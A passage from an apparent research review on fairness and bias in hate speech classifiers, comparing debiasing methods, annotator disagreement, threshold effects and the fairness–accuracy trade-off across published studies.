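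Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) give a causal version of the argument in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*. They imagine a world in which a protected attribute, such as race, has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome, such as whether someone repays a loan. In that world, the groups have equal rates of the outcome, and fairness and performance no longer conflict. They adjusted simulated and real mortgage data to approximate this world and found that fairness no longer reduced performance on the adjusted data.

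The argument only partly applies to hate speech. The group named in a sentence can affect the correct label, since "Artists are parasites" isn't hate speech and the same sentence about Muslims is. People also attack some groups more than others, so the rate of hate speech differs between groups even if every label is correct. But swapping one protected group for another should usually leave the label unchanged, as HateCheck assumes. If annotators were more lenient about attacks on women, a classifier that treated the groups alike would be closer to the truth but score worse on the annotators' labels.

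Equal opportunity can sometimes recover the right classifier from such labels. Suppose annotators miss a random 30% of the hateful posts about women. The posts they did label hateful are still a representative sample, so the share of them that a classifier catches is a good estimate of the share it catches of all hateful posts about women. Equal opportunity requires this share to be equal across groups, which counteracts the lenient labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies this effect on a simplified data distribution. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier on the true data is already fair and that the bias meets certain conditions. However, real annotators don't miss posts at random. Davidson's crowd workers were lenient about sexist slurs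 in particular, so the posts they labelled hateful would under-represent those slurs.

The kind of bias in the data also matters. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines Wick's experiments and finds that reweighting the training data corrects selection bias, meaning a skewed choice of examples, but not label bias. Hate speech datasets have both, with selection bias coming from keyword searches and label bias from annotation. Dixon's added text and Mozafari's weights address selection bias. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), flipping the labels of a disadvantaged group harmed fairness much more than reducing the group's share of the data. If hate speech data behaves similarly, checking the labels on comments about gay people may help more than adding new comments.

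Scholars still disagree about how to describe the trade-off. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, say researchers rarely examine the assumption that accuracy and fairness are opposed. Poe and Elmestari (2023) consider the trade-off a constraint that exists whatever anyone thinks of it. Menon and Williamson's proof shows that Poe and Elmestari are right when the labels and the measure of fairness are fixed. But someone has to choose both, and most of the difficulty with hate speech lies in that choice.

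### What accuracy against majority labels measures

Even unbiased annotators disagree about hate speech, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that language researchers typically reduce their answers to a majority vote and treat it as the single truth. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined what this does to accuracy on HateXplain, where three annotators labelled each post. They disagreed on about half the posts. The researchers trained BERT in three ways and scored it against the majority label:

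| Training labels | All test posts | Posts with agreement | Disputed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Share of annotators for each label | 69.1% | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| A separate output for each annotator, averaged | 68.8% | 82.6% | 54.5% |

An overall accuracy of 69% therefore doesn't reflect the accuracy on either half of the test set. The first classifier was "wrong" on 42% of disputed posts. On 29% of disputed posts, it chose the same label as the one annotator in three who disagreed with the majority, which accounts for about seven in ten of its errors on these posts.

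Some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and 40% wouldn't. The majority of three random annotators will call it hateful only

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 \approx 65\%$$

of the time. A classifier that always gives the more popular answer would score 65% on posts like this, and no improvement in the classifier could raise that.

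In 43% of the disputed posts, the annotators disagreed only about whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive". They often highlighted much the same words to justify different labels, which suggests that they had different thresholds for hate speech and hadn't misread the post. But with three annotators per post and no information about who they were, the researchers can't rule out carelessness.

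Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't solve the problem and that dataset builders must change how they collect labels. Their test puts the alternatives at a disadvantage, though, because they trained two classifiers to represent disagreement among annotators but scored both against the majority vote, which discards it. When the third classifier was wrong about posts on the line between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the first, so an operator could more easily send such posts to a human.

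Small drops in accuracy mean little when annotators disagree about many of the labels. In one of Mehra's HateXplain experiments, masking lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 30 posts, in a test set where annotators disagreed on roughly 950. Masking could have made the classifier worse, or it could have moved some borderline posts to the label chosen by the outvoted annotator. Differing definitions of hate speech also make accuracy hard to interpret. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, all four language models failed on the same HateCheck case 9.5 times as often as chance would predict. Most of these shared failures involved personal abuse that the models count as hate speech and HateCheck doesn't.

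### Missed hate and the choice of threshold

Accuracy gives a missed attack the same weight as a wrongly flagged comment, and harmless comments usually far outnumber attacks. A correction could have these effects on 10,000 comments:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged, of 9,900 | 200 | 150 |
| Hateful comments missed, of 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 98.2% |

Accuracy rises even though the classifier misses three times as much hate. The extra misses harm the targets of the attacks, who may belong to the group that the correction was meant to help. Masking in Ramponi and Tonelli's experiments probably also made the classifier miss more hate.

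A correction may also lower every score without making the classifier any better at telling hateful from harmless text. This has the same effect as raising the threshold, so a lower false positive rate at a single threshold doesn't show that the classifier has improved. It is fairer to adjust the uncorrected classifier's threshold until it misses as much hate as the corrected one, then compare false positives for each group. If the uncorrected classifier does equally well, changing the threshold would have given the same benefit as the correction.

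The right threshold for flagging a post depends on how common hate is. On a test set of Indonesian tweets, the classifier in *A Comparative Study of PyCaret AutoML and CNN-BiLSTM* (2026) caught 919 hateful tweets and missed 192, and it flagged 233 harmless tweets and passed 1,282. The study describes the two kinds of error as reasonably balanced, but 42% of the tweets in this set are hateful. With the same error rates on a platform where 1% of posts are hateful, 10,000 posts would produce 83 correct flags and about 1,520 false ones, so 95% of the flags would be wrong. An operator there would need a much higher threshold and would miss more hate as a result.

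A language model that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust, but changing the prompt can have a similar effect. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that when the prompt defined hate speech, Llama 3 missed less of it but seemed to flag more harmless text. Correcting a model through its prompt therefore requires the same check as correcting it through training.

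### Removing every comment about a group

The most drastic way to prevent stereotypes about groups is to train only on comments that mention none. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, tried this with BERT on Civil Comments. They trained one classifier on 360,975 mixed comments and another on the same number of comments with little or no identity content, according to the dataset's labels. Overall ROC-AUC was 0.970 for the mixed training set and 0.973 for the filtered one, so the filtering seemed to cost nothing. The results for each group were different:

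| Comments about | Subgroup AUC, mixed | Subgroup AUC, filtered | BPSN AUC, mixed | BPSN AUC, filtered | BNSP AUC, mixed | BNSP AUC, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 0.861 | 0.817 | 0.870 | 0.944 | 0.973 | 0.927 |
| Black people | 0.866 | 0.837 | 0.850 | 0.913 | 0.977 | 0.955 |
| Muslims | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.880 | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.938 |
| Women | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.960 |
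| Average of nine groups | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.903 | 0.942 | 0.970 | 0.950 |

For most groups, BPSN AUC rose and BNSP AUC fell, which means the filtered classifier produced fewer false positives but missed more toxic comments. Toxic comments about gay people scored below harmless background comments in 7.3% of pairs, up from 2.7%. Subgroup AUC fell for seven of the nine groups and tied for two, so it was generally worse at telling toxic from harmless comments about the same group.

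Bikkanur and Zorian's results support the claim that a classifier needs training texts about a group. They removed the harmless comments about gay people along with the toxic ones, so the classifier lost the examples it needed to tell the two apart. The experiment doesn't show that a classifier needs a skewed selection of such texts, so it doesn't support their broader conclusion that bias in the training set is "actually necessary to make accurate classifications".

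The researchers attribute part of the result to class proportions, reporting 13 harmless comments per toxic one in the filtered set and 5 in the mixed set. The second figure doesn't match their counts. The mixed column adds up to 1,186,986 harmless and 103,241 toxic comments, or 11.5 to 1. The ratio is 5 to 1 only among comments about groups. The proportions in the two sets were therefore similar and probably explain little. The counts for each set also total about 1.29 million, far more than the stated training size, so they probably describe the pool from which the researchers sampled.

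The filtering probably also missed some comments that mention gay people or Muslims. The filtered pool has 1.29 million comments, but only about 450,000 in the whole collection have identity labels, so most of the pool must have been unlabelled. Removing every comment that mentions these groups might have had a larger effect.

### Tests on new platforms

If a stereotype holds in the training data but not elsewhere, removing it should lower accuracy on data like the training data and raise it elsewhere. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, built an extreme case from Civil Comments. In every set, half the comments were toxic and half were about a chosen group. The rule "a comment about this group is toxic" was right 80% and 90% of the time in two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

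They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which adds a penalty if the best settings for the classifier would differ between training sets. A clue whose strength varies between sets becomes costly to use. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Group | Familiar data, ordinary | Familiar data, invariant | Reversed data, ordinary | Reversed data, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
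| Muslims | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

The classifier lost three to six points on familiar data and gained five to ten on reversed data for three of the four groups. For comments about Black people, it lost 4.7 points and gained 9.9, so the correction helps overall if more than about a third of the operator's comments are like the reversed data. For comments about LGBTQ people, that threshold is just over half. An association is unlikely to reverse completely on a real platform, and a weaker change would bring a smaller gain.

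The corrected classifier was still poor, since guessing would score 50% on the reversed data. Adragna and colleagues found that it relied on comment length, which happened to be a stable clue in both training sets. Using length is less offensive than using a stereotype about Muslims, but length isn't evidence of toxicity either.

Masking group names doesn't always improve performance on new platforms. In Ramponi and Tonelli's tests, it lowered average F1 on other platforms as well as on the original one, so the names must have carried some useful information in both cases. Better training data may improve performance on other datasets more reliably. Garg and colleagues describe a study that limited the Waseem and Hovy collection to 250 toxic tweets per author and added toxic tweets from the Davidson set. Performance on a third dataset rose substantially, though Garg and colleagues suspect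 that similar topics in the training and test data helped.

### The approaches side by side

Each row gives the main published result for one approach, with the most important reason to doubt it.

| Approach and study | Effect on bias | Effect on performance | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalising words (Badjatiya and colleagues) | Much more even scores on templates | ROC-AUC up on templates | A shared tag makes scores even automatically |
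| Masking group names (Ramponi and Tonelli) | False positives about halved | F1 down 1–2 points | Panda's group found no benefit |
| Masking names and their proxies (Panda and colleagues) | False positives about halved on real comments | Accuracy down 0.4 points | Also hides real evidence of abuse |
| Swapping genders (Park and colleagues) | Much smaller gaps in error rates | ROC-AUC down about 0.01 | Templates don't match the task |
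| Adding harmless text (Dixon and colleagues) | False positives 29% less uneven | ROC-AUC almost unchanged | May skew other words |
| Training on hard examples (Zhou and colleagues) | Fewer false positives on identity terms | Accuracy up 0.3 points | Rests on about 12 tweets |
| Correcting dialect labels (Zhou and colleagues) | Fewer false positives for African-American English | F1 down 0.7 points | Test labels have the same errors |
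| Penalising word importance (Kennedy and colleagues) | Flagged news articles more than halved | F1 down 1.2 points, within noise | Weaker effect in a partial rerun |
| Pairing swapped sentences (Garg, Perot and colleagues) | Much smaller counterfactual gap | ROC-AUC almost unchanged | Equal scores can be equally wrong |
| Predicting the group too (Vaidya and colleagues) | Combined bias score slightly better | ROC-AUC and F1 up | Extra weights may explain it |
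| Removing comments about groups (Bikkanur and Zorian) | Fewer false positives, more missed toxicity | Overall ROC-AUC unchanged, lower for most groups | Incomplete removal |
| Invariant training (Adragna and colleagues) | More equal error rates | Down on familiar data, mostly up on reversed data | Artificial test set |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because their measurements differ. The false positive rates were measured on different kinds of harmless text: news articles in Kennedy's study, social media posts in Ramponi and Tonelli's, and Wikipedia comments in Panda's. Equality differences sum the gaps across about 50 terms in Dixon's study and across two genders in Park's. Pinned Bias depends on the word list, so a low value for "lol" and "yo" can't be compared with a low value for "gay" and "muslim".

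Performance figures are also hard to compare. ROC-AUC on templates isn't comparable with ROC-AUC on real comments, and F1 changes with the threshold and the share of hateful texts. Even two studies of the Davidson tweets may not be comparable, because some researchers count "offensive" tweets as hateful and others don't. The language models' balanced accuracy of over 0.95 on HateCheck can't be compared with any figure in the table, because none of the studies in the table used HateCheck.

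Comparisons within one study are safer if the researchers used the same data, words and measures throughout. For example, Garg, Perot and colleagues tested masking, swapping and logit pairing side by side. No study in the table compares generalisation against either logit pairing or an importance penalty on the same data.
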